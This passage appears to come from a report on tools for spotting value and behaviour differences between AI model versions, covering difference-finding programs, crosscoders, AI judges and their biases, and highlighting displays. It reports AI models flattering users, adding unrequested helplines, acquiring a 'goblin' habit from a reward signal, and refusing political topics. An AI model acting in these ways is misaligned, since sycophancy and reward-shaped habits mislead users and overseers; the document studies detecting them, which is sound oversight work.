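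Across the three tests, the two programs were about equally accurate, but the direct one described differences in more general terms. For example, when the direct program reported that the Gemini preview used tables to organise information, the sparse autoencoder program reported more pipe and hyphen characters. A third method, which compared the models' predictions token by token, also found mostly formatting differences. The more general descriptions are probably more useful for comparing values, because a reviewer is much more likely to have an opinion about harmful advice than about punctuation.

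### Missed differences and false alarms

As with critique models, a reviewer who checks only the listed differences cannot tell how many others the program missed. A developer can estimate the number by planting differences, as in the first two tests.

Another option is to compare the program's list with one made by people. Dunlap and colleagues used an earlier project in which 200 annotators compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and identified ten main differences. VibeCheck found most of them. It missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that ChatGPT takes questions literally where people pick up on hidden meanings. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o failed to propose these differences because it had the same weaknesses. The annotators' list may have gaps too, so agreement with it doesn't show that a program found everything.

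The sparse autoencoder variant can also miss differences that its features don't cover. Jiang and colleagues used a published set of 65,536 features. About 4,000 of these had no label, which they suggest may be because the company that released the set had removed many harmful features. A program without a feature for some kind of harmful content may have trouble reporting that a new version produces more of it.

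A reviewer may miss a listed difference if the list is long and an AI model chooses which entries are worth reading. Kempf and colleagues had three AI models rate how interesting each hypothesis was, from 1 to 5. The plain statement that the Qwen model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice averaged 2.67. The sparse autoencoder variant produced a clumsier hypothesis that mixed harmful suggestions with the use of words like "as" and "or", and it averaged 4.33. A reviewer who read only the hypotheses rated 3 or higher would have skipped the clearest description of the problem.

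Kempf and colleagues used the ratings to compare the two programs, but they also suggest that practitioners could filter hypotheses by whichever measure they need. They told the AI raters to penalise purely stylistic hypotheses unless the impact is clear. Some of OpenAI's testers described GPT-4o's sycophancy as a change in tone, and a filter based on these ratings might have removed a hypothesis worded that way. Reviewers should therefore be able to see the full list, including the low-rated hypotheses.

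These programs can also list many differences that aren't real. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when AI models search for patterns in a single model's behaviour. For several common methods, the false discovery rate (the expected share of reported behaviours that aren't real) was between 40% and 95%. The rate could be higher or lower when comparing two versions.

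Long lists make false alarms more likely, even if each hypothesis is tested on unseen prompts. Suppose a behaviour appears in only 5 of the 500 test pairs, and the two versions don't differ in how often they show it. There is a 1 in 32 chance that all five instances come from the version that the hypothesis names. A list of 40 such hypotheses would contain, on average, about one that is false but has an accuracy of 100%.

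Madras and colleagues reduced the false discovery rate to about 10% by using half of the prompts to find behaviours and half to test them, and by requiring stronger evidence for longer lists. As a result, they missed 36% of the true discoveries on average. They then developed a method that recovers some of these by adjusting the standard of evidence to the number of hypotheses actually tested.

### Looking beyond a fixed set of prompts

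If a fixed set of prompts doesn't bring out a difference, the program could write its own prompts. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI agent that sends prompts to both models, reads the answers and decides what to ask next, for up to ten rounds. They instructed it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. They ran it 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

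On real pairs of Gemini models, the agent found several candidate value differences. When users asked for help with severe violence or making weapons, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused and often added an unrequested suicide helpline. Gemini 3 Pro refused briefly and offered a helpline only if the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused unsafe requests with a stock phrase, while 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied and otherwise explained its refusal and suggested alternatives. Spot checks supported these findings, though the published examples are only the three per pair that another AI model rated most interesting.

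The Google DeepMind team also ran the agent on two copies of the same model, where any reported difference is a false alarm, and the agent reported few. Any developer can easily run this check before trusting a program's list. In another test, the team planted behaviours that appeared only under certain conditions, such as replying in French to short prompts. The agent was better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. The condition matters when comparing values because a reviewer may approve of a version that is blunt only with users who ask for bluntness but object to one that is blunt with everyone.

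The agent failed on the Gemma model that assumes a female user, just as the other programs had. It instead reported shorter answers and fewer reminders that the model is an AI. The team argues that the test was at fault, because the training had also changed the model in more noticeable ways. But an ordinary update may also combine one important change with many obvious ones.

Developers can also use information that outsiders usually lack. The research company Goodfire proposes exaggerating the effect of training so that rare behaviours become common enough to notice. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives each candidate a score, and Goodfire's method changes the scores as follows:

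amplified score = score after training + α × (score after − score before)

If training raised the score of a flattering word from 1.0 to 1.2, an α of 5 would raise it to 2.2. A reviewer might then notice the flattery after reading a few dozen answers instead of the thousands it would normally take. The exaggerated answers show which way the model has moved but not how often users will encounter the behaviour.

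A developer can also compare the models' internal activity directly. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a network to separate the features two models share from those only one has. In models from different developers, they found several features that clearly relate to values. One in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B corresponds to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When the researchers suppressed it, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. Amplifying a feature for American exceptionalism in a Llama model made the model's answers more nationalistic, but suppressing the feature had no notable effect, so a feature that exists in only one model doesn't always visibly change its ordinary answers.

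Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), an account of the same project, reports that a single comparison can produce thousands of features unique to one model, and only a few may matter. It suggests that the method might have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, but the researchers didn't test this.

### OpenAI's goblins

People noticed that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" more often, and an AI system later helped to find the cause. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal habits. A safety researcher had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in its answers and asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming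 at the time.

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's staff and users noticed an even bigger increase in mentions of goblins, and a second investigation followed. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including "Nerdy", which had instructions to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. PC Gamer reports from OpenAI's figures that mentions also rose by 64% in the default personality and by 737% in one called Quirky, but fell in Efficient and Professional.

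OpenAI suspected that something in the training for these personalities was responsible. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. One reward signal stood out, an automated score that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. It favoured the outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets, which meant that OpenAI had unknowingly been training the model to use them.

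That explained the goblins in Nerdy but not elsewhere, so OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. According to OpenAI, the habit spread because, once the reward had made goblins more common, some of the model's outputs containing them became training data, which made the model still more likely to mention them. A search of GPT-5.5's training data found many examples, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

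OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), people discovered the instruction after GPT-5.5's release, and OpenAI published its explanation soon afterwards.

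Mentioning goblins is a habit of style, but a reward signal can spread a value in the same way. If the score for a friendly personality happened to favour answers that agree with the user, the model might become more agreeable in every setting. Codex made the cause of the goblin habit easier to trace, but only after people had specified which words to search for.

A difference-finding program might not have raised the suspicion by itself. If one answer in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before GPT-5.1, a 175% rise would mean just under three in 10,000, and a sample of 1,000 answers would probably contain none. The program would have been much more likely to detect the change with prompts that included the Nerdy instructions, but nobody had a reason to single out that personality until the goblin mentions had already spread.

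## AI judges that score which answer shows a trait more

Once a developer knows which trait to look for, an AI judge can check for it in every release. To check for flattery, for example, the judge reads a prompt and two answers and picks the answer that flatters the user more. A program then compares the picks with its record of which version wrote which answer. If the judge picks the new version's answer much more often than the old one's, the new version probably flatters users more. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o did not track sycophancy, which a judge of this kind could have measured.

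In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source toolkit that works this way. They have since updated it with models from 2026. Many of its 40 built-in traits concern format or tone, but some are closer to values, such as agreeing with the user, reinforcing the user's anger, refusing to answer and including ethical considerations. Developers can also add their own.

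### From picks to a score

The judge's instructions list several traits, and for each one the judge replies A, B, both or neither. The toolkit shuffles the order of the two answers and leaves out the models' names. It treats "both" and "neither" as ties and calculates three numbers:

relevance = pairs in which the judge picks one answer / all pairs

kappa = (agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)

strength = kappa × relevance

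Agreement is the share of untied pairs in which the judge picks the version of interest. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance. Researchers usually estimate chance agreement from the labels, but here the shuffling fixes it at 0.5, because a judge that ignored the text would pick each version half the time.

Suppose the judge compares 500 pairs of answers for flattery. It scores 100 as ties and picks the new version in 280 of the other 400. Agreement is 280/400, or 70%, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4. Relevance is 400/500 = 0.8, and strength is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Strength runs from −1 to 1. A value near 0 means the versions hardly differ or the trait hardly ever came up.

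Subtracting the old version's share of all pairs (120/500, or 24%) from the new version's (280/500, or 56%) gives the same figure. Kempf and colleagues' objection to such combined numbers therefore also applies to strength, which does not distinguish a rare but one-sided difference from a common but slight one.

Strength can never exceed relevance, so rare behaviours always score close to zero. Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers in which people had chosen the better one. The judge found one answer more offensive than the other in only 70 pairs. In those pairs people mostly preferred the more offensive answer (a kappa of 0.74), yet the strength was 0.005. Findeis and colleagues chose this weighting so that rare traits would not outrank common ones such as formatting. This suits descriptions of a model's general personality, but a developer looking for value differences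 should read kappa and relevance separately.

The choice of prompts also affects how often the judge finds a difference. It found a difference in ethical considerations in 19% of those 10,000 everyday pairs, compared with 48% of pairs from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about controversial and value-laden topics.

### Results for Llama, Claude, GPT and Gemini

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Around the same time, an experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, and some users noticed that the two versions behaved differently. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the prompts that the Arena version had already answered and had the judge compare the two sets of answers. The Arena version scored 0.97 for longer answers, 0.95 for enthusiasm and 0.92 for complimenting the user's question. Anyone who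 read a few pairs would have noticed differences this large. The scores also show where the two versions hardly differed, such as in refusals (−0.02), although a rare behaviour would also score near zero.

Findeis and colleagues then tracked Claude, GPT and Gemini models over about a year, comparing ten models' answers to 500 everyday prompts with GPT-4o's. Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users' questions far more than GPT-4o did (0.55), but Gemini 3 Pro did so about as often as GPT-4o (−0.03). Scores for ethical considerations stayed between −0.06 and 0.11 for all ten models. GPT's personality was the least stable, with its highest- and lowest-scoring versions 0.26 apart on an average trait, compared with 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. GPT's biggest changes were in formatting and length.

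The toolkit can also measure which traits raters favour when they choose the better answer. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 answer pairs, human experts, human non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo rated the same pairs. All three favoured similar traits, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured them more strongly. The strength of the preference for longer answers was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. For formal language, it was 0.10 to 0.13 for the humans and 0.17 for GPT-4 Turbo.

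Findeis and colleagues suggest that the AI rater may follow simpler rules than people do. Another possible reason is that an AI judge also labelled the traits, and two AI models may agree on which answers use "formal language". Either way, a developer who asks an AI judge which version is better may get an exaggerated form of common human preferences. Asking about one named trait at a time at least makes clear what the judge should measure.

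To check the judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash), two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs for ten traits without seeing its picks. When a trait applied, the judge picked the same answer as the humans 88% of the time on average, as often as the two humans agreed with each other. It matched the humans only 64% of the time on which answer was more factually correct.

Deciding whether a trait applied at all was harder. The two humans agreed 82% of the time, but their average kappa was only 0.34, because they would often have agreed by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found a similar gap for all 21 AI judges it tested. On one widely used benchmark, 85% agreement with human experts corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Developers should therefore be wary of judges advertised by their raw agreement with people.

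The ten traits in the human check included refusals and an avoidant tone, but not flattery or ethical considerations. Findeis and colleagues warn that some value-related traits may be inherently ambiguous, so a developer would need to repeat the check for the traits that matter in a given release.

### Changing the judge

Findeis and colleagues also had a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, label the nearly 5,000 comparisons from the tracking study. For each trait, they ranked the ten models by how strongly they showed it and compared the two judges' rankings. The median correlation was 0.830, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even one judge's ranking varies with the sample of answers, so the highest correlation they could have expected was 0.927. When both judges found that a model differed significantly from GPT-4o on a trait, they agreed on the direction 95.5% of the time.

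The judges agreed less about the size of the differences. Changing the judge typically shifted the difference between two model families on a single trait by about 0.1, and at most by 0.54. Same-family preference may explain part of this, but the judges may also interpret some traits differently. GPT-5.1, which belongs to neither judge's family, scored 0.03 for casual language with the Gemini judge and 0.63 with the Claude judge.

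*AgentLens* (2026), which compares coding agents, similarly reports that two judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons of two leading agents, but both preferred the same agent on average.

Two versions of one product belong to the same family, so a judge's bias for or against that family should partly cancel out. Findeis and colleagues publish strengths that can be used to check how far this happens. The table shows how much each judge's scores changed from the chat version of GPT-5 to the chat version of GPT-5.1. Changes can be larger than 1 because each score is relative to GPT-4o.

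| Trait | Change with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Change with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | −1.08 | −1.07 |
| Compliments the user's question | −0.30 | −0.39 |
| Includes ethical considerations | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Casual language | −0.09 | +0.54 |
| Confident statements | −0.25 | +0.62 |

The judges agreed almost exactly about length and fairly well about compliments, but they reported opposite changes in confidence. GPT-5.1's answers were much shorter, so perhaps one judge treated a short answer without qualifications as confident, while the other looked for confident statements, which a short answer has less room for. A more precise description of the trait might have prevented the disagreement.

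Such contradictions were rare. The published scores cover 40 traits across seven steps from one version to the next, counting the step from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7, which makes 280 changes. The judges reported opposite changes of more than 0.1 each in three of these cases, all concerning confidence.

As a rough guide, a difference in strength of less than 0.1 between versions is no larger than what a change of judge typically produces, and with 500 prompts the sampling error alone can be nearly that large. Between 0.1 and 0.5, a developer can trust the direction of the difference if a second judge from another family finds it too. A difference above 0.5 is larger than nearly all the shifts between judges, but a second judge is still worth having, as the +0.62 for confidence shows, especially if the trait is open to interpretation. By this standard, GPT-5.1 did compliment users less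 than GPT-5, but the drop in ethical considerations remains uncertain.

Scores for many value-related traits never get near these thresholds on everyday prompts. No model scored above 0.09 for agreeing with the user, with any judge. A developer who cares about such a trait needs prompts that bring it out, such as ones where the user states a false belief or proposes a bad plan. Comparing the two versions directly, as in the Llama test, also helps, because comparing each with a third model adds noise. If the developer replaces the judge between releases, the new judge should rescore the old answers, or the change of judge could look like a change in the model.

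### Answer order and length

In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced AI judges of chatbot answers and found that these judges could favour an answer because of its position or length. Most later tests also ask which answer is better, not which shows a trait more, so their figures are only a guide to how large the errors might be when a judge compares values.

Norman and colleagues measured how far each of their 21 judges strayed from picking the first answer half the time. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro but 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge that Findeis and colleagues used. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so a developer who checks only whether a judge repeats its verdicts could miss this bias.

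Newer judges are often less biased by the order of the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for five language models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older ones. They also tested eight typed decision models, much cheaper judges that return probabilities instead of text. All eight were biased by order, despite instructions to ignore it.

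The effect of answer order also depends on the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that, on a test of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second answer in 87% of the cases where its verdict depended on the order. Norman and colleagues had found only a mild bias in the same model on chatbot answers. *DIAL* (2026) reports that the effect also varies with the difficulty of the comparison.

Subtle differences seem especially hard to judge. In *Tampered ML* (2026), AI judges compared original machine-learning research with versions that contained a planted flaw. They often picked the original when the two were shown in one order but not when the order was reversed. Their correct picks in these cases were rarely lucky guesses, because the more capable models had usually identified the flaw in their explanations. Two versions of a model often give very similar answers, so value comparisons could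 easily have the same problem.

Shuffling the answers prevents order from favouring either version, but it turns the bias into noise, which makes real differences look smaller. Suppose a judge ignores the text in a quarter of the pairs and picks the first answer. It would then pick the first answer 12.5 points more often than an even split, and a true kappa of 0.4 would shrink to 0.3. If the judge favours the first answer only in close calls, the loss is smaller, at about 6% according to a formula in *OSCAR* (2026).

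The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, counts a win only if the two verdicts match. This doubles the number of judgments, and pairs with conflicting verdicts become ties, which lowers relevance. *OSCAR* estimates how much each judge's verdicts are affected by answer order, answer length and a shared model family, and corrects for all three.

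Length by itself now has little effect on which answer AI judges prefer. In Norman and colleagues' test, the correlation between extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 models penalised padding, whereas one of the older models had rewarded it.

Length can distort a comparison of traits, because a longer answer has more room for warnings, compliments and moral remarks. GPT-5.1's apparent drop in ethical considerations may reflect its shorter answers. A developer could check by repeating the comparison on pairs of similar length. If the difference disappeared, that would suggest length was the cause.

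Tone may be a similar problem. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, rewriting an answer in an emotional tone changed the 2026 models' verdicts about as much as the older models'. If the new model version is warmer, a judge might rate it as more agreeable or empathetic than its advice justifies.

### Rubrics and earlier scores

Instead of comparing pairs, a developer can have the judge score each answer separately, for example from 1 to 5 for caution, using a rubric that describes each score. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the order of these descriptions matters. Listing them from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 changed between 20% and 46% of the scores, depending on the judge and the test. GPT-4o, one of the two largest judges, changed at most 24% of its scores, while the smallest, Qwen3-8B, changed up to 46%.

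Listing the rubric's score descriptions from 5 down to 1, instead of in the conventional order, sometimes brought the scores closer to those of human raters, but a random order tended to make them less accurate. If the judge scores both versions with the same rubric, some of the error should cancel out. The greater danger is that a developer rewrites the rubric between releases and compares the new scores with the old ones.

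Li and colleagues also found that judges were most accurate when the prompt included a sample answer that deserved full marks. When judges score values, someone has to decide what earns full marks, such as how cautious the advice to the would-be baker should be. The developer should write or approve the sample answer, because a judge model that wrote its own would set the standard as well as apply it.

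Earlier scores can also influence a judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an earlier score below 4, which the researchers had picked at random. In those runs, seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average. The drop was 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4 for GPT-4.1, but almost nothing for some others.

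In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 marketing messages that an older system had labelled incorrectly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it did not see the old label, but only 11.3% when it did. A judge that sees the old version's scores might similarly miss a real change in the new version.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. Telling it to disregard earlier results stopped it from losing accuracy on the messages that the older system had labelled correctly, but did not reduce the drop in scores on the text they tested. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that drop larger. The safer solution is to leave out the earlier scores and anything that reveals which version wrote which answer.

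## Highlighting and side-by-side displays

Highlighting only suggests where to look, so it should interfere less with the reviewer's own judgment than an AI judge or a critique model, which gives the reviewer a conclusion to accept or reject. Highlighting can still distort a comparison if reviewers skip whatever is not highlighted.

### Marking the words that differ

The simplest displays compare two answers word by word. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) describes a browser tool that shows two models' answers side by side, scrolls them together and highlights the words that appear in only one of them. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) presents a Google tool that instead highlights the words both answers share.

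Suppose a user asks whether voting should be compulsory, and the older version replies: "Governments could make voting compulsory, because high turnout makes elections fairer. Critics reply that people have a right to stay at home." The table shows what LLMbench's method would highlight in three possible answers from the newer version.

| Newer version's answer | Highlighted in that answer | Change in stance |
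|---|---|---|
| Governments should make voting compulsory, because high turnout makes elections fairer. Critics reply that people have a right to stay at home. | "should" | An option has become a recommendation |
| States might require every citizen to vote, since broad participation produces more representative results. Opponents object that abstaining is a legitimate choice. | 19 of the 22 words | Little or none |
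| Governments could make voting compulsory, because high turnout makes elections fairer. | Nothing | The counterargument is gone |

The amount of highlighting is a poor guide to the size of a value difference. In the third case, the display would highlight the missing sentence in the older answer, so a reviewer who reads both sides could still find it, though this is harder if the newer version has also reworded everything else. In a longer answer, the display could miss the change from "could" to "should", because the older version might have used "should" somewhere else.

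Much of the highlighting may also be due to chance. When Berry sent one prompt to Gemini 2.0 Flash five times, the answers had an average word overlap of 42%. Adding a full stop to the prompt produced an answer that had a 33% overlap with the original. A developer can gauge this variation by first comparing two answers from the same version.

LLM Comparator also counts phrases across all the answers. It might show that "Here's an example" appears 150 times in one model's answers and three times in the other's. Kahng and colleagues watched six Google employees use the tool on their own evaluations. One searched for "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately" to find refusals, which is a quick way to check for one kind of value difference. Participants also wanted to assess broader qualities such as safety, but counting phrases is not enough to do that.

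LLM Comparator also displays an AI judge's scores. In a study of the tool, one participant hid the scores and tried to predict them from the answers. Reviewers could do the same to avoid anchoring on the judge's scores. The study recorded how people worked but not whether their conclusions were right.

### Highlighting by meaning

LLMbench can also colour words by their function, using categories that the linguist Ken Hyland developed for academic writing. Hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" appear in blue, and boosters such as "clearly" and "must" appear in green. There are five other categories, and a bar below each answer shows the proportion of each category. If a new version has become more assertive, its answers may contain less blue and more green. But a word's function can vary with context. For example, "you must be exhausted" expresses sympathy rather than a command. Berry calls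 the use of these categories on AI answers experimental.

*Evalet* (2025) describes a more flexible method, which extracts fragments from many answers based on the function each serves in relation to a chosen criterion, then maps the fragments. If the criterion were how an answer treats opposing views, such a tool might group "people have a right to stay at home" with "abstaining is a legitimate choice", although they share almost no words. But the software then determines what counts as an opposing view, and the reviewer may not notice what it misses.

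To flag something missing from both answers, a tool needs a list of what an answer should contain. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) does this for explanations of answers about images. An AI model lists the things in the image that matter to the question, and the tool shows which of them the explanation mentions. A developer could similarly list the main considerations for each contested question, though whoever wrote the list would be deciding which considerations matter. If the list for compulsory voting contained turnout and the right to abstain, the third answer in the table would cover one of the two.

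A response can also mention a consideration without treating it properly. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, an explanation got full marks for mentioning a cow and a sheep even though it misdescribed the relationship between them.

Hossain and colleagues tested ExCritique with 16 AI researchers and practitioners, 12 of them PhD students. Each spent ten minutes looking for faulty explanations or questionable scores with ExCritique and ten minutes doing the same with a spreadsheet-style display of the same kinds of information. Participants flagged an average of 2.44 potential problems with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet (p = 0.04). They opened about the same number of examples with each.

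Nobody checked whether the flagged problems were real, so some of the extra ones may have been false alarms. ExCritique differed from the other display mainly by letting participants filter examples by score and explore them on a map. The result suggests that such tools help people choose what to read, but it is not evidence that highlighting helps. The participants also had images to check the explanations against, which reviewers comparing values do not have.

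### Matching sentences across many answers

A reviewer with dozens of answers from each version needs to know which passages correspond. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, developed a method that groups similar sentences from similar places in different answers. For two sentences X and Y, it calculates:

text similarity = (words of X that are in Y + words of Y that are in X) / (words in X + words in Y)

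score = 1.5 × text similarity + position similarity

The method can group two sentences if their score is above 1.2, and at least 70% of the sentences in a group must come from different answers. In the voting example, the "could" and "should" sentences share ten of their eleven words, so their text similarity is 20/22, or 0.91. If two sentences in the same position have a position similarity of 1, the score is about 2.4, so they go together. The reworded opening sentence shares no words with the original, so its score is only 1.0 and it stays separate, although the stance is the same.

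The reviewer can see the groups of matching sentences in two ways. A grid shows the full answers, with matching sentences in the same colour. The other view lists each group's sentences in a column and greys out words that repeat the line above, so that a changed word such as "should" stands out. Coloured squares show which model wrote each sentence. This view can reveal an omission that is hard to see in a single pair of answers. If most of the older version's answers mention the right to stay at home and the newer version's do not, nearly all the squares in that group will be the same colour.

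Gero and colleagues tested their display with 24 graduate students. The students had up to ten minutes to list differences between 25 GPT-3.5 answers and 25 GPT-4 answers giving advice on skimming a book or preparing for an exam. They did this once with the new display and once with a plain list. With the new display, they found significantly more differences but also spent longer on the task, an average of 9.7 minutes instead of 8.8. The display combined highlighting with a side-by-side layout, so it is unclear how much the highlighting contributed. The researchers counted the differences students listed but did not report whether those differences were real.

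The highlighting changed how some people read. One participant stopped reading sentences in full when their colour showed that similar ones had come before. This saves time, but a reviewer who does this could miss the word "should" in a familiar sentence. Another participant assumed that uncoloured text was probably unique.

In eight further case studies, people used the display for their own work. A journalist noticed that a prompt had failed once in 50 attempts, a failure that would be easy to miss when reading a few answers. But when a writer generated stories and poems, the answers varied so much that the grid highlighted nothing. Participants rarely wanted to see many more than 100 answers at once, which is far too few to detect small changes in rare behaviours.

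### Showing token probabilities

LLMbench can colour each token of an answer by the probability the model gave it. Tokens above about 70% stay plain, and the rest range from pale yellow to deep red. Clicking on a token shows the alternatives. In one of Berry's examples, GPT-4o continued a sentence with "and", which had a probability of 49%, but it had a 37% chance of ending the sentence instead.

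Displaying the probabilities of alternative words can show whether a difference between two answers was largely due to chance. Suppose the older version gave "could" a probability of 52% and "should" 45%, and wrote "could", while the newer version gave them 47% and 50%, and wrote "should". The answers take different stances even though the versions hardly differ at that point.

Probabilities are harder to compare across two whole answers. LLMbench matches tokens by position, but the 26th token of one answer may belong to a different thought from the 26th token of the other. Different models may also divide text into tokens differently. A low probability may only mean that the model had several near-synonyms to choose from. Some providers do not release token probabilities, and Berry found that Anthropic's public API did not. Berry reports no user study, so it is unknown whether the colours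 help reviewers.

Kempf and colleagues avoided the problem of position by giving both models the same text. In their comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one version wrote an answer, and both then predicted each of its tokens. The researchers scored each position as follows:

score = KL divergence / (entropy of one model's prediction + entropy of the other's)

KL divergence measures how much the two predictions differ, and entropy measures how uncertain each one is. At the positions with the highest scores, the researchers had each version write 20 short continuations, and an AI model described how the two sets differed.

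The method found real disagreements, but most were in formatting or minor wording. For example, when a user asked for an anniversary message, the preview version used heading marks in all 20 continuations and the stable version used bold type in all 20.

The formula may be part of the reason, because it gives higher scores to places where both models are confident. The score is about 40 if one version uses a certain heading mark 99% of the time and the other 1%, but only 0.06 if one version chooses "should" over "could" 60% of the time and the other 40%. A developer looking for value differences might get better results by not dividing by the entropies, or by ignoring formatting tokens.

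### What readers miss in unmarked areas

If highlighting draws attention to some passages, reviewers may miss more in the others. Researchers have studied this problem in breast cancer screening, where software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and a trained reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 60 cases, half of them cancers, to 20 readers with the software and 19 other readers without it. They deliberately chose many cancers that the software had missed. The table shows how often readers correctly recalled the patient.

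| What the software did | Readers with software | Readers without software |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram. Excluding them raises the figures for cancers with no marks to 33% with the software and 54% without it, which is still a large gap.

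The software may not account for all of the difference between the two groups. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the groups at random, and the unaided readers also did better on cancers that the software had marked correctly, though not significantly. The unaided readers also recalled more healthy patients, so they may have been more willing to recall any patient. In addition, the software missed two thirds of the cancers in this set. All the aided readers had taken part in an earlier trial in which it missed about 30%, and nobody told them that it would be less reliable this time.

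A stronger comparison comes from that earlier trial, in which 50 readers judged the same 180 cases with and without the software. The original analysis found no significant effect on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* and found two opposite effects. The software raised the detection rate of the 44 weaker readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered that of the six best readers by 14.5 points on the 15 difficult ones. The analysis was exploratory, and six readers is a very small group. Still, it suggests that a developer should not assume that its most experienced reviewers are immune to being hindered by such software.

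*The message matters* (2024) reports that later laboratory studies also found that people miss more cancers when the software fails than when they work without it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) suggests two reasons. A mark may lead people to search other areas less thoroughly, and it may affect how they judge something they have already found. In one experiment, participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the software had marked the wrong place. A reviewer might likewise notice an unmarked change in advice but dismiss it as a matter of style.

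The analogy with mammograms is closest when an AI model chooses what to highlight, because reviewers may assume that an unmarked passage is harmless. It is weaker for word-by-word displays, which mark far too much. A cancer also has a definite location and can be confirmed by biopsy, whereas a value difference may be spread over hundreds of answers. Experiments on labelling text, such as Schroeder and colleagues' test of pre-highlighted labels, are closer to a reviewer's task. The effect may well be in the same direction for values as for mammograms, but there is no reason to expect the same percentages.

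Showing the marks later may reduce the harm. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, trained students to find cancers that appeared in one mammogram in ten. When they had to answer before seeing the marks and could then revise their answer, they missed fewer cancers than when the marks were there from the start, with no increase in false alarms. Another group of students could choose whether to see the marks, and looked at them in only 34% of cases.

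Reviewers comparing two model versions could read the answers and record a judgment before the highlighting appears. They would still need to read carefully the first time. An eye-tracking study that Kunar cites found that people searched less of an image when they knew marks would follow.

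## Values that AI judges bring to the comparison

AI judges may favour some values over others, as human reviewers do. A judge might reward caution, for example, or treat a liberal argument as neutral. Such a bias does not always distort a comparison of two versions, because the same judge scores both and the bias may cancel out.

### When a bias cancels out

Suppose a judge's average score for a version is the true value of whatever the developer wants to measure, plus a bias:

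score = true value + bias

Subtracting the old version's score from the new version's gives:

difference in scores = difference in true values + (bias for new version − bias for old version)

If the bias is the same for both versions, the part in brackets is zero, and the difference in scores is correct however large the bias is. A judge's bias towards a particular feature cancels out only when both versions show that feature equally often.

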